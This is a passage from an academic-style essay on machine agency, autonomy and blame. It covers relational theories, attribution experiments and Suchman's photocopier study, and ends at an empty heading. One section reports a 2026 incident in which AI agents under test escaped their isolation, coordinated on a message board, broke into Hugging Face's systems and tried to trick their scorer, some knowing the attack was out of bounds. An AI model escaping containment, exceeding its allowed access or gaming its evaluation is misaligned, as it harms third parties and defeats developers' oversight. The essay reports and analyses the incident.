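The German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer kept the idea that agency is spread over a network of many parties, but they divided it into grades, as *Extended Creativity* (2025) describes. The lowest grade is bringing about a change, as a hammer does. The next is the ability to do otherwise, which a driverless car has when it picks one of two lanes. The third is acting on purpose, which people often attribute to an entity whether or not it has purposes. These grades distinguish a speed bump from a car that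 brakes for a child, which Latour's definition does not.

### Where people draw the line

Latour still begins with things that then join networks. The feminist theorist Karen Barad, who trained as a physicist, argues instead that individual things emerge through their interactions. *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (Suchman, 2016) explains this view, known as agential realism. Practices make what Barad calls agential cuts, which separate one entity from another and leave something out each time. Agency is therefore, in Barad's words, "not an attribute, but the ongoing reconfiguring of the world".

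Suchman describes a sociable robot called Mertz, which researchers at MIT put in a lobby for a week. Some passers-by filmed themselves talking to it. The researchers wanted to know whether Mertz recognised faces and words, while Suchman watched how people behaved with it. The visitors exaggerated their speech and manner until the robot could respond to them. When they turned to one another to laugh and puzzle over it, it became an object again. How capable Mertz looked at a given moment depended partly on how much effort its visitors made.

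Barad draws on quantum physics, where the experimental setup helps determine whether light behaves as waves or as particles. Physicists dispute what that implies even for light, and it implies nothing directly about robots. Evidence for the claim that humans and machines emerge from their relations therefore has to come from cases like Mertz. Those cases support the more modest claim that what a machine can do depends on what people do around it, but they do not show that there was no robot before the visitors arrived.

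Suchman and Jutta Weber applied this line of thought to weapons. In *Human–machine autonomies* they reject "the premise that autonomy can be adequately understood as being an intrinsic capacity". In the abstract of their working paper, reprinted by Geographical Imaginations, they propose to treat agency and autonomy as effects of discourses and material practices that join humans and machines or mark the differences between them. Put as an argument, their case is that a machine always acts within a configuration, a particular arrangement of people, machines and procedures. To call the machine autonomous, someone must first draw a line around it and count what lies outside as "human input". People draw that line through practices such as tests, contracts and directives, and could have drawn it elsewhere, so autonomy is an effect of those practices.

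The premises do not support so strong a conclusion. Solubility is a property of salt, even though salt dissolves only when somebody puts it in water and chemists had to decide what counts as dissolving. A munition might likewise show its independence only inside a configuration, while much of that independence still comes from its own sensors and software. The premises do establish that nobody can state how autonomous a munition is without saying where the line runs and what surrounds the munition.

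Suchman has since put the claim more bluntly, in an interview with the communication scholar Caja Thimm titled *There is no such thing as a machine that acts outside of relations with humans* (Suchman and Thimm, 2024). This is true of every machine that people build and use, but no adult human acts outside such relations either, and we still call some adults more independent than others. Thomas Christian Bächle argues similarly in HIIG's *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023). He divides autonomy into self-sufficiency (the ability to look after oneself) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). No entity has either in full, so he agrees with the computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues that "autonomous systems" is strictly a misnomer. But by that reasoning we could not call any table flat, because no table is perfectly flat. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across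 Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites the same work by Bradshaw and colleagues for a more useful conclusion, that autonomy comes in degrees and has several dimensions, one of which is the setting in which people deploy the system.

Suchman and Weber want to keep a distinction between people and machines. They ask readers to recognise that the two are inseparable in modern war and also to mark out human responsibility within law and politics. These requests seem to conflict, because if practices draw the line between people and machines, other practices could move it. Suchman and Weber answer that such lines have real effects, so we should choose them with care. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), Suchman had already moved the question from what human-like machines are to how people make humans and machines similar or different in practice, and with what consequences. To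 hold people responsible, though, Suchman and Weber need a further premise, for instance that only people can give reasons for a killing and suffer a penalty for it. That premise is plausible, but it is a claim about what people and machines can do, and its truth doesn't depend on where anyone draws a line.

### Agency as a licence

In their 2024 article *The Matrix of AI Agency*, Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski ask how people tell agents from non-agents, and under what conditions they start to treat AI systems as agents. They leave aside the question of what agency really is. Societies have differed on whether spirits, animals, children and companies count as agents. Only an entity that counts as an agent can be blamed, make promises or owe an explanation. Anicker and colleagues call granting this status the social licensing of agency. Not everyone can grant it. A court that recognises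 a company changes the company's standing, but a child who scolds a doll does not change the doll's.

The word "licence" also reveals a limit of the account, since a theory of licensing explains a machine's permission to operate but not its ability. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked a licence of this kind for self-driving cars. In October 2023 the state suspended Cruise's permits to run taxis without drivers, after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The software could drive just as well the day after the suspension as the day before, though regulators presumably hope that their permissions follow ability.

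Timaite and Castelle go further than Anicker and colleagues and hold that agency is meaningless without social accountability. To test AI research against this standard, they searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations back to earlier definitions and forward to later uses. They then chose a few influential definitions and recorded in a grid whether each one locates agency in an individual or spreads it over several parties. They also recorded which elements of flexibility (controlling behaviour, composing it to achieve something, anticipating how others will react) and accountability (receiving praise or blame, having a right to act, having a duty to act) each definition includes. These elements come from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman.

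The grid holds six definitions from the 1990s, all of which include control and composition. Five treat agency as a property of an individual and leave out accountability. The exception is Cristiano Castelfranchi's. He worked on systems of many interacting programs and described autonomy as a social notion, and his agents anticipate one another and can owe favours. None of the six definitions mentions praise, blame or entitlement. In recent papers, Timaite and Castelle find talk of "increasing agency" and, in an OpenAI white paper, of "agenticness" as a helpful property. They suspect such language will help companies shift blame onto their products.

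The definitions do look individualist, but six hand-picked definitions cannot show how common that view was, and the grid partly determines the result in advance. Someone who defines agency to include accountability will find accountability missing from definitions that engineers wrote for another purpose. Timaite and Castelle similarly criticize researchers who test language models for deception. Some of these researchers tell a model to want something, then report that it schemed to get it. Timaite and Castelle compare them to Azande diviners, who assume that witchcraft caused a misfortune and use an oracle to find the witch. The criticism is fair for experiments of that design, but it does not cover a model that does something harmful when nobody has suggested it.

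The sociologist Harry Collins also thinks that intelligence depends on social context, but he uses this to distinguish people from machines. He argues that people learn how to act in new situations by living among other people, which machines do not do. In his view, machines seem competent because their users quietly correct their output. For example, when a calculator converts a height of 69 inches to 175.26 centimetres, a person filling in a form writes 175, because she knows that nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. Collins published this argument in 1990, and language models have weakened it, since they are trained on a great deal of what people write for one another and will usually round the figure without being asked. Their users still make corrections, but fewer of them, and on harder tasks.

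### Two cars on the same roads

The strongest challenge to the relational and attribution accounts comes from ordinary engineering practice. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that AI agency is useful because people can give a system a goal and some constraints and leave it to find the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every turn. Some systems find the means much better than others. Two cars may have the same roads, passengers and remote staff, yet one may run ten times as long before anybody has to help it. Since both cars have the same relations to people, and people say the same things about them, the difference must lie in the cars.

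That argument refutes the view that machine autonomy exists only in how people talk about machines. It also counts against the anthropologist Laura Ahearn's claim, quoted by Timaite and Castelle, that agency is not a measurable quantity. She may be right about social standing, but we can measure how many hours a machine works without help.

The best reply accepts the measurement and asks what has been held fixed. Suppose engineers record the average number of hours each car drives before a person has to step in (the figures are invented):

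| | City with good maps, dry roads | Small town, snow |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 100 hours | 5 hours |
| Car B | 40 hours | 20 hours |

Which of two cars is more autonomous can depend on where they are driven, without being a matter of opinion. Suppose car A needs help once per 100 hours in the city and 20 times per 100 hours in snow, while car B needs it 2.5 times in the city and 5 times in snow. If a share *s* of the driving takes place in snow and the rest in the city, A needs 1 + 19*s* interventions per 100 hours and B needs 2.5 + 2.5*s*. The two are equal when *s* is 1/11. A company that drives in snow for less than one hour in eleven will find A more autonomous, a company that drives in snow more often will find B more autonomous, and both will be correct.

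The conditions include people's work as well as the weather. People drew the city's maps and decided that a remote adviser's hint counts as an intervention while a map update does not. On this reading, Suchman and Weber are right that a machine has no amount of autonomy on its own, and the engineers are right that machines differ. If one car performs better than the other under every condition that anyone cares about, calling it the more autonomous car is true and harmless. But a figure measured under one set of conditions can mislead when it is quoted without them, for instance when a test-range result appears in a sales brochure.

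### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. The agents, copies of a language model that could run programs, had to solve hacking exercises. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 used a message board to communicate. Some got online and told others how, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

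Saying that the agents in the swarm "wanted" something assumes that they can have desires. For Searle, they wanted and knew nothing. They wrote sentences about their plans the way the man in his Chinese room writes Chinese, by following rules without understanding the words. On this view, only people acted, so OpenAI would be responsible for a dangerous process that it had failed to contain. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't help an engineer work out which model might do the same again.

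Dennett's stance does help with that. Many agents already had the answers they needed to submit, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they spent days trying to get around the check. According to OpenAI, there was no such check, and the effort did not improve their scores. A false belief about the scorer explains this behaviour in one sentence, and any description of the computation would be far longer. But it is easy to attribute the wrong belief. In July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. A month later Wijk and colleagues, who had read the agents' written reasoning, reported that agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical and had joined in anyway. This reasoning is imperfect evidence, since models' explanations of themselves can be unreliable, but it was enough to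 overturn an attribution. That would be strange if attributions were only conventions.

The answer under Floridi and Sanders's conditions depends on the level at which the system is observed. Someone watching the message board sees participants respond to one another, start projects unprompted and change their methods as they learn. The model's stored numbers, however, stay the same while an agent works, so an observer at that level sees no adaptation.

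Latour would add more actors, including the exercises and the shared software that carried the messages. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Without them, the agents would have lost much of their motive. Hundreds of agents would have gone back to failing separately if the board had been removed. OpenAI is also an actor in this account, but Latour's definition doesn't distinguish it from the software.

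Suchman and Weber's question is where the accounts draw the line between machine and company. OpenAI's phrase "dangerous actions that no human directed" is accurate in the sense that nobody ordered an attack. But OpenAI's staff chose the exercises and ran the agents with reduced safeguards, and the company found that training had reinforced some of the model's more elaborate cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. If the action includes the training, OpenAI did a large part of it, so the machines acted alone only if the action begins with the order to attack.

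Casper's worry therefore applies only in part, because OpenAI itself supplied much of the evidence against it. According to CyberScoop, the company concluded that it had failed as much at alignment (making a model's aims match its developers' intentions) as at security. The limits of the outside inquiry are more troubling. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own handling of the affair were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues state these limits openly, and they took no payment for the assessment. Even so, their independent account includes very little about what the company's managers were thinking, though it covers the agents' thinking at length.

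The case also supports the engineers, because the arrangement of people and software cannot explain all the differences in how the models and agents behaved. Two models took part, and OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to one of them, an unreleased research model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent. The comparison was not controlled, and the most active agents had also used an enormous amount of computation. But individual agents also differed, and at least one that came across the attack judged it malicious and refused to take part.

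A year earlier, Timaite and Castelle had asked whether anyone would praise or blame an AI agent, and they expected the question to sound absurd. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a reader asked for the name of the agent that had refused, so that people could honour and remember it. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, the stored numbers that make it work, which treats the model as a hazard rather than as something to blame.

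## When do people treat a machine as acting on its own?

People can see motives in things that are not even machines. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed undergraduate women a two-and-a-half-minute film, approximately, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The psychologists made the film by moving cardboard shapes a little at a time across a lit glass plate and photographing each position.

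They asked the first group, 34 women, only to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though near the end she called the large triangle "he". All the others saw the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

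Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes as persons and asked them ten questions. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. Because the instructions told this group to see persons, their answers show only how closely viewers agree once they do. Heider and Simmel traced much of the agreement to the shapes' motion. Viewers called the disc timid, for instance, because it withdraws during the fight and never hits the large triangle. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more, and in one the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill.

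Probably none of these women believed cardboard could be angry. They may have talked about bullies and lovers because it was the shortest way to describe what they saw. Heider and Simmel did the same when they listed one scene as "T and t fight, T wins", and they explain that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated. Dennett's chess player has a similar reason for talking about what the program wants.

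The film's makers also seem to have designed it to tell a story, and many researchers went on using it for decades. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a newer test with 32 new animations and 66 viewers, but the researchers designed these animations to depict social plots too. Neither experiment can show how often people see motives in movement that nobody meant to look social, such as a factory robot's.

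### Who gets the blame

Experiments on machines often measure blame, because blaming a machine seems to commit a person to more than describing it as an agent for convenience does. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, people gave it more credit and blame, and gave themselves and the other participants less. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less but didn't blame the robot any less.

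Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan found a larger shift. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), they showed 164 people several workplace accidents that involved a person and a robot. People who read that the person was operating the robot usually blamed the person. Those who read that the robot was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it usually blamed the robot, according to North Carolina State University, where Gillan works. But the second description also gives the person less to do, so someone could reasonably blame the person less without having any view about whether the robot acts on its own.

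To isolate the effect of calling a machine autonomous, Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, kept what the people did the same and changed little more than the machine's name. In one of their 24 accidents, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod impales his shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" was. Each of the 145 participants read about eight accidents, four with each label, and rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

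The statements covered blame and what psychologists call perceived agency. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a 2007 survey in which people rated 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Their answers varied along two dimensions, agency (planning and action) and experience (sensations and emotions). Agency in this sense requires something like a mind, so it is much narrower than Latour's definition, which includes speed bumps.

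The label "autonomous robot" raised agency ratings by 0.27 points and blame by 0.29. A second experiment with 143 people gave similar results, 0.30 and 0.35. Ratings of experience stayed near the bottom of the scale under both labels, so people did not need to think the robot could feel anything in order to blame it more. (Feelings may still matter when people do ascribe them. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* (2024) reports experiments by Minjoo Joo in which AI systems that seemed to have human-like minds drew more blame.)

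Dawtry and Callan think the label leads people to see more agency in the robot and therefore to blame it more. In the first experiment, each extra point of agency went with 0.57 more points of blame, so the label's effect through agency is 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.15 points, roughly half of its total effect on blame. This calculation assumes that seeing agency causes blame. People might also blame the robot first and then credit it with the agency that blame seems to require. Dawtry and Callan considered this unlikely and did not test it.

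The study compared "autonomous robot" with "machine", so both the adjective and the noun changed. Testing "autonomous machine" and "robot" as well would have shown which word affected people's answers. One of the three blame statements said only that the machine "caused this accident to happen". People can agree with that without blaming the machine, just as they can say that a falling tree caused an accident.

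The effects are real but small, and a third experiment shows how easy they are to exaggerate. Dawtry and Callan told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot that a technical operator deploys on an officer's orders during a raid on a terrorist's compound. In circumstances that are not fully clear, the robot fires its machine gun, and a civilian girl later dies. Half the participants had read about a robot with better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and less human oversight. Their mean ratings were as follows:

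| | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's agency | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame for the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame for the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame for the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants blamed the robot a little more when it was sophisticated, but both average scores were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, meaning that on average they disagreed that the robot was to blame. They blamed the officer and the operator much more, and the robot's sophistication did not reliably change how much they blamed either one.

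### A missile strike and a hidden half of the sample

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a dilemma in which a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent must decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would risk a child's life, while cancelling the launch would risk a terrorist attack. More than 80 per cent of the participants included in the analysis said the missile should be launched, whichever of the three was deciding.

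Those participants were a selected group, however. Only 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51 per cent about the drone. Nearly half of the people asked about the drone were therefore left out of the comparison, and of any average for how much people blame it. They were the ones least inclined to treat it as something that could do wrong. The gap between the two figures is odd, because both machines face the same choice. Perhaps the word "drone" suggests an aircraft, and "artificial intelligence agent" something that thinks.

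Among those who did judge, blame depended on who made the decision and what they chose. Malle and colleagues suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure. People accept orders and a place in the chain of command as justification for a pilot who launches a strike. They are less willing to accept the same justification for a drone, although it belongs to the same armed force.

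In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots less than soldiers who acted themselves. As the soldiers became less involved, the blame moved to others. The figures for the officer in Dawtry and Callan's *Hazardous machinery* were flat, but those experiments varied something different. McManus and colleagues compared a soldier who does harm himself with one who leaves it to a machine, while Dawtry and Callan's officer orders the robot into the compound in both versions. Autonomy seems to reduce the blame on a person when it replaces something that person would have done, but a more capable robot does not obviously reduce the blame on the officer who sent it.

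### Chatbots

In a 2024 experiment, Fabian Anicker and his co-author Flaßhoff had people interact with ChatGPT itself and then fill in a questionnaire. Timaite and Castelle report that some participants' answers treated the chatbot as an agent and others' did not. This fits the theory of social licensing, which holds that agency is a status people grant. It fits equally well with a simpler account, in which agency is a fixed property of the machine and people could disagree about it because it is hard to judge from a conversation.

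In a larger survey reported by the Sentience Institute, 975 people rated 26 entities, including some AI systems, and placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency. They rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock. The survey appeared in early 2025, and people who have since watched a program work through a long task by itself might give higher ratings for agency. Still, most respondents had probably never thought that they were talking to something less capable of planning than an ant. Some may have thought the question was about whether AI systems have minds at all, and answered no.

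People also assign responsibility partly according to which party the grammar of a sentence makes the agent. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) extended this older finding from psycholinguistics. "The system rejected the application" and "the bank rejected the application using the system" can describe the same event, but a newspaper that uses the first sentence encourages its readers to blame the system.

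### Arguing with a robot, and burying one

Psychologists at the University of Washington tested how people reacted when a robot had apparently cost them money, rather than asking them about an imagined accident. In the experiment, described in the university's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), a humanoid robot called Robovie ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize, then miscounted the items and refused to award it. Most participants argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent said that it was at least partly to blame.

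A researcher was controlling Robovie from another room, so the robot was not acting on its own. The participants saw only a robot that talked and kept score, and their behaviour therefore shows only what impression it made on them. Arguing with the robot does not prove that they took it for an agent, because a person may argue in the hope that someone is listening, or because it is natural to reply when spoken to.

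Ethnographers watch people who deal with a system every day and who know more about how it works. *And say the AI responded?* (Dahlin, 2023) describes people as switching between registers, sometimes granting an AI system autonomy and sometimes denying it, and as coordinating their perception of its autonomy with one another. A user might say "it decided" when an output surprises her and "it only does what we set it up to do" when a manager asks who approved the result, and each remark could suit the situation. Dahlin concludes that the way people and the system engage with each other in practice explains more about such relations than the formal delegation of tasks does. If so, a document that lists the software's tasks will be a poor guide to how autonomous users consider the software to be.

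Bomb-disposal robots are an unusually clear case because their operators know they are steering them by remote control. Julie Carpenter, then a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, for a study she completed in 2013. They described the robots as tools, but some gave them names, and they spoke of frustration, anger and sadness when one was destroyed. A person could say that the loss mattered because the robot was important equipment, and then add "poor little guy". Some also regarded the robot as an extension of their own bodies and blamed themselves when it moved clumsily, which is almost the opposite of treating it as something that acts on its own.

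In *Requiem for a War Robot*, the anthropologist Roberto González (2022) describes a funeral at Camp Taji in Iraq for Boomer, a robot of a little over 30 pounds that a roadside bomb had blown apart. The troops sounded "Taps", fired a salute and decorated Boomer with a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. A Marine told González about another robot, nicknamed Johnny 5, that had survived so many bombs that its unit drew tattoos on it with marker pens. When a bomb destroyed it, each member of the team reportedly took home a tattooed part. The Marine introduced this ending with "story has it", and other remarks that González quotes come from a Reddit discussion, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such rituals were.

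Some teams hated their robots. Another Marine told González about a robot that accelerated for no reason and would "steer whichever way it wanted", often into a ditch beside a suspected bomb. The team eventually drove it over a pressure plate on purpose and blew it up.

The Marine speaks of what this robot wanted when he describes its controls failing, though it was as remote-controlled as Boomer. This fits an earlier laboratory finding, cited by Dawtry and Callan, that people attribute more agency to robots that behave unpredictably. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot has little reason to explain its movements by anything but his own commands until it swerves without being told to. The first explanation that comes to mind then is that the robot has a will of its own, even if he suspects a loose wire.

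People can grieve for a machine or name it without thinking that it acts on its own. The soldiers at Camp Taji could mourn Boomer while knowing that somebody had steered it to every bomb, much as sailors mourn a ship. González himself mentions Melanesian islanders who name their canoes and bus drivers in India and Guatemala who decorate their vehicles.

### Ratings, remarks and conduct

The experiments and the fieldwork therefore disagree partly because they record different things. On the questionnaires, attributions of agency and blame rise with a machine's autonomy, but outside them people held a funeral for a machine with almost no autonomy. A questionnaire records which statements people will accept when asked. Dahlin recorded what people say and do at work, and the Marines' stories are about conduct, though González heard them years later.

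*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested whether people who agree that a robot "knew" a risk mean it only figuratively, as they might say that a thermostat "knows" the temperature. The 513 participants read about a person, a company-like group or a robot that knowingly risks causing serious harm, and they attributed knowledge to all three at similar levels. When they could choose to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they mostly did not. This counts against the figurative reading, but it does not show that their idea of literal knowledge includes consciousness or understanding, since many people would also say literally that a phone knows where it is.

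In the same experiment, people were less willing to blame the robot when harm followed than when it didn't. Timaite and Castelle take the research to mean that, once a robot has hurt someone, people look for a human to hold responsible. If that is right, a blame rating depends on who else is available to blame, as well as on what people think of the machine.

A survey that questions each person once cannot distinguish disagreement between people from the switching that Dahlin describes, however well its questions are worded. Suppose half of a chatbot's users always rate its agency at 7 and half always rate it at 1. This is disagreement, which Anicker and Flaßhoff's result seems to show. Now suppose every user switches between 7 and 1 during the day, spending equal time at each. In both cases, the survey will find about half the answers at 7, half at 1 and an average of about 4. Only a study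 that questions the same people repeatedly, in different situations, can tell the two apart, and none of these blame experiments did so.

How people treat a machine needs as much interpretation as what they say about it, even though conduct may look like better evidence. The soldiers who held a funeral for the robot Boomer had kept sending it towards bombs because that was its job, and they would not have used a human comrade in the same way. Carpenter's interviewees told her that their feelings for the robots did not affect their work. She worried that attachment might one day make an operator hesitate to risk a robot. A record of such hesitation putting a person in danger would be far stronger evidence than a funeral, but her interviews could not provide one because they covered only what operators said about their decisions.

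Anicker now leads a project, running from April 2025 to March 2028, that addresses part of this gap. According to the DIID, an institute in Düsseldorf, the planned experiments will test whether attributing agency to language models changes how the models affect their users. The project is also meant to develop separate indicators for explicit attribution, such as a questionnaire answer, and for implicit attribution, which a person may show without calling the model an agent.

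## What happens when people and machines carry out a task together?

Questionnaires and interviews record what people say about machines, usually afterwards, so researchers who want to know what happens during a shared task have to record the task itself. In the early 1980s, Lucy Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people trying to make photocopies. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), she used the recordings to challenge most AI researchers' assumption at the time that people act by carrying out plans.

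### A photocopier with an expert attached

Users had complained that one of Xerox's large copiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time. They were plainly confused, and so was she. She could not tell from watching what had gone wrong, so she decided she needed video.

The copier she filmed was attached to a computer and screen, an "expert help system" that gave users instructions one step at a time. The system first asked what kind of original the user had and what copies they wanted. It matched the answers to a stored plan, a list of steps with requirements such as "document cover closed". Whenever a sensor registered a change, the program worked backwards from the last step until it found a requirement that the machine did not yet meet, then displayed the instruction for meeting it.

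This method let the program skip steps. One pair of users found that their page was too large and started again with the reduction setting. The cover was already closed, so the screen went straight to the instruction to press Start. The machine had no record of their first attempt and could not detect whether there was a page on the glass, but skipping the earlier steps made it seem to have noticed what they had done.

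Later on the same tape, the same method failed. The users had made loose copies of the pages of a bound document and wanted to go on to the final copies, but their job description still listed the document as bound, so the screen displayed instructions to start on the bound document again. One of them tried opening and closing part of the machine, hoping "it'll think we're done", but she moved the wrong part. Suchman points out that opening and closing the document cover as well would have worked.

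Suchman filmed only first-time users, often in pairs. When two people share a job that either could do alone, they have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the pairs gave a running commentary without a researcher asking for one. She gave users tasks that had already caused trouble in offices, then left them to work on their own. Her recordings therefore can't show how often such trouble occurs, but they show in detail how it develops.

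She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first held the users' talk and any actions the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could. The third held what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for that response. The two middle columns contain everything that passed between the users and the machine, while the outer columns show what the users meant by their actions and what the designers meant by the machine's responses.

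### Four copies of page one

In one recording, two users want four copies of a loose document of several pages. The transcript, shortened and partly paraphrased, runs as follows:

| Users' talk and actions that the machine could not detect | What the machine detected | What the machine displayed or did | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| | A document in the feeder | Instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
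| One user looks for the button; her partner points to it on the screen | Start selected | Four copies, then a message that the copies have been made | The job is complete |
| "So it made four of the first?" She looks at the screen and says "Okay" | Nothing | Instruction to remove the originals | The feeder is still full |
| She takes out page one | An empty feeder | Instruction to remove the copies | Only the copies remain |
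| She holds page two over the feeder, asks "Does it say to put it in yet?" and puts it in | A document in the feeder | Instruction to remove the originals | The feeder is full again |
| She says that she has moved the original and put in the second page | Nothing | No change | The feeder is still full |

The users made their mistake before anyone spoke. Older copiers took pages one at a time, but this one took the whole stack. The users apparently did not read the on-screen instruction to load all the originals, probably because they thought they already knew what to do, and they loaded a single page. The sensor detected a document in the feeder. Since "all the originals" could have been one page, the program displayed the next instruction, which the users took as a sign that they had done the right thing.

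Anyone who knew the copier and heard the user ask, "So it made four of the first?" would have realized that there were more pages and that the users had misunderstood the feeder. The machine could not hear the question. The user then looked at the screen, as she might look at a person she had just asked, and read that the copies had been made, which was consistent with her guess.

The user swapped page one for page two to start the next round of copying. The program detected that the feeder had been full, then empty, then full again, so it returned to the instruction to remove the originals. She took "remove the original" as a description of what she had just done. From then on, the machine would not continue until she emptied the feeder, while she waited for it to copy page two.

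Engineers could have prevented this mistake by making the machine check for a single page. Suchman accepts this but says that such a test only substitutes for hearing what the users say, and that other misunderstandings would need other tests. Although one could also blame the users for not reading the screen, people who work together make similar mistakes all the time and usually correct them within seconds. Suchman reproduces an interview in which a college counsellor reads out a student's past courses and the student gives a grade for each. The counsellor then moves on to current courses, which have no grades yet, in much the same manner. When the counsellor says "English 101?", the student neither nods nor answers. This alerts the counsellor to the problem, and he or she adds, "That's what you've got now." The student then nods.

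The copier's users expected it to follow some of the conventions of conversation. They took a new instruction to mean that their last action had been right, and a long silence to mean that they had left something out. A repeated instruction could mean either "do it again" or "you did it wrong". In another recording, the copier displayed an instruction to slide the document cover shut, but the users closed the whole hinged unit around it instead. This put the machine back in an earlier state, so it again displayed the instruction to open the unit. The users took this for the next step, though one admitted that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down". People seldom repeat a misunderstood instruction word for word, so new users had no reason to suspect that they were in a loop.

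People can find meaning in random answers. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* recounts an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked someone they believed was a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found consistent advice in them. When two answers conflicted, some students decided that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind. A user's feeling that a machine has understood her is therefore weak evidence that it has.

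### What plans do

Suchman begins her thesis by contrasting two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as he goes. He can point towards the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course in advance. Suchman claims that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. She calls this situated action, meaning that people work out what to do in the circumstances they meet, using plans as one resource among others.

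She accepts that people make plans, but argues that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She compares a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it, but the traveller still has to work out how the map corresponds to the ground. The 1987 book based on the thesis adds that it is "wrong to imagine plans as controlling actions" (quoted in Svein, 2023, *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*). A plan did control the copier's program in this way, while its users had to work out from each instruction what the plan was.

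Suchman (2021) argues in *Talk with Machines, Redux* that a plan does not fully specify what a person does, even when everything goes according to plan. For example, a shopper with "bread" on their list still has to work out which aisle to try and what to do if there are only rolls. Readers often take Suchman to mean that people improvise when plans fail, which she calls a mistranslation.

Suchman's point that plans are incomplete is hard to dispute, since no description of an action can include every detail. But because it applies to every plan, it does little to show how much a given plan matters. A shopping list that names the shop, the shelf and the brand leaves a shopper with much less to work out than one that reads "something for dinner", although neither is complete. Suchman also claims, more boldly, that people have the abilities needed to fill such gaps, while for computers the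 problem is "profound, and unsolved". Better machines could disprove the part about computers.

Suchman published a second edition, dated 2007 and renamed *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. She kept the argument about plans, annotated the original text to show where her thinking had changed, and added chapters on newer work in computing and in the social study of science. In the additions, she widened her question from what a user and a machine could find out about each other to how people distinguish humans from machines. She also discussed imaginaries, which she says in the opening pages are "realized in material ways". Her later account of autonomy grew out of this wider question.

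### A cockpit that remembers

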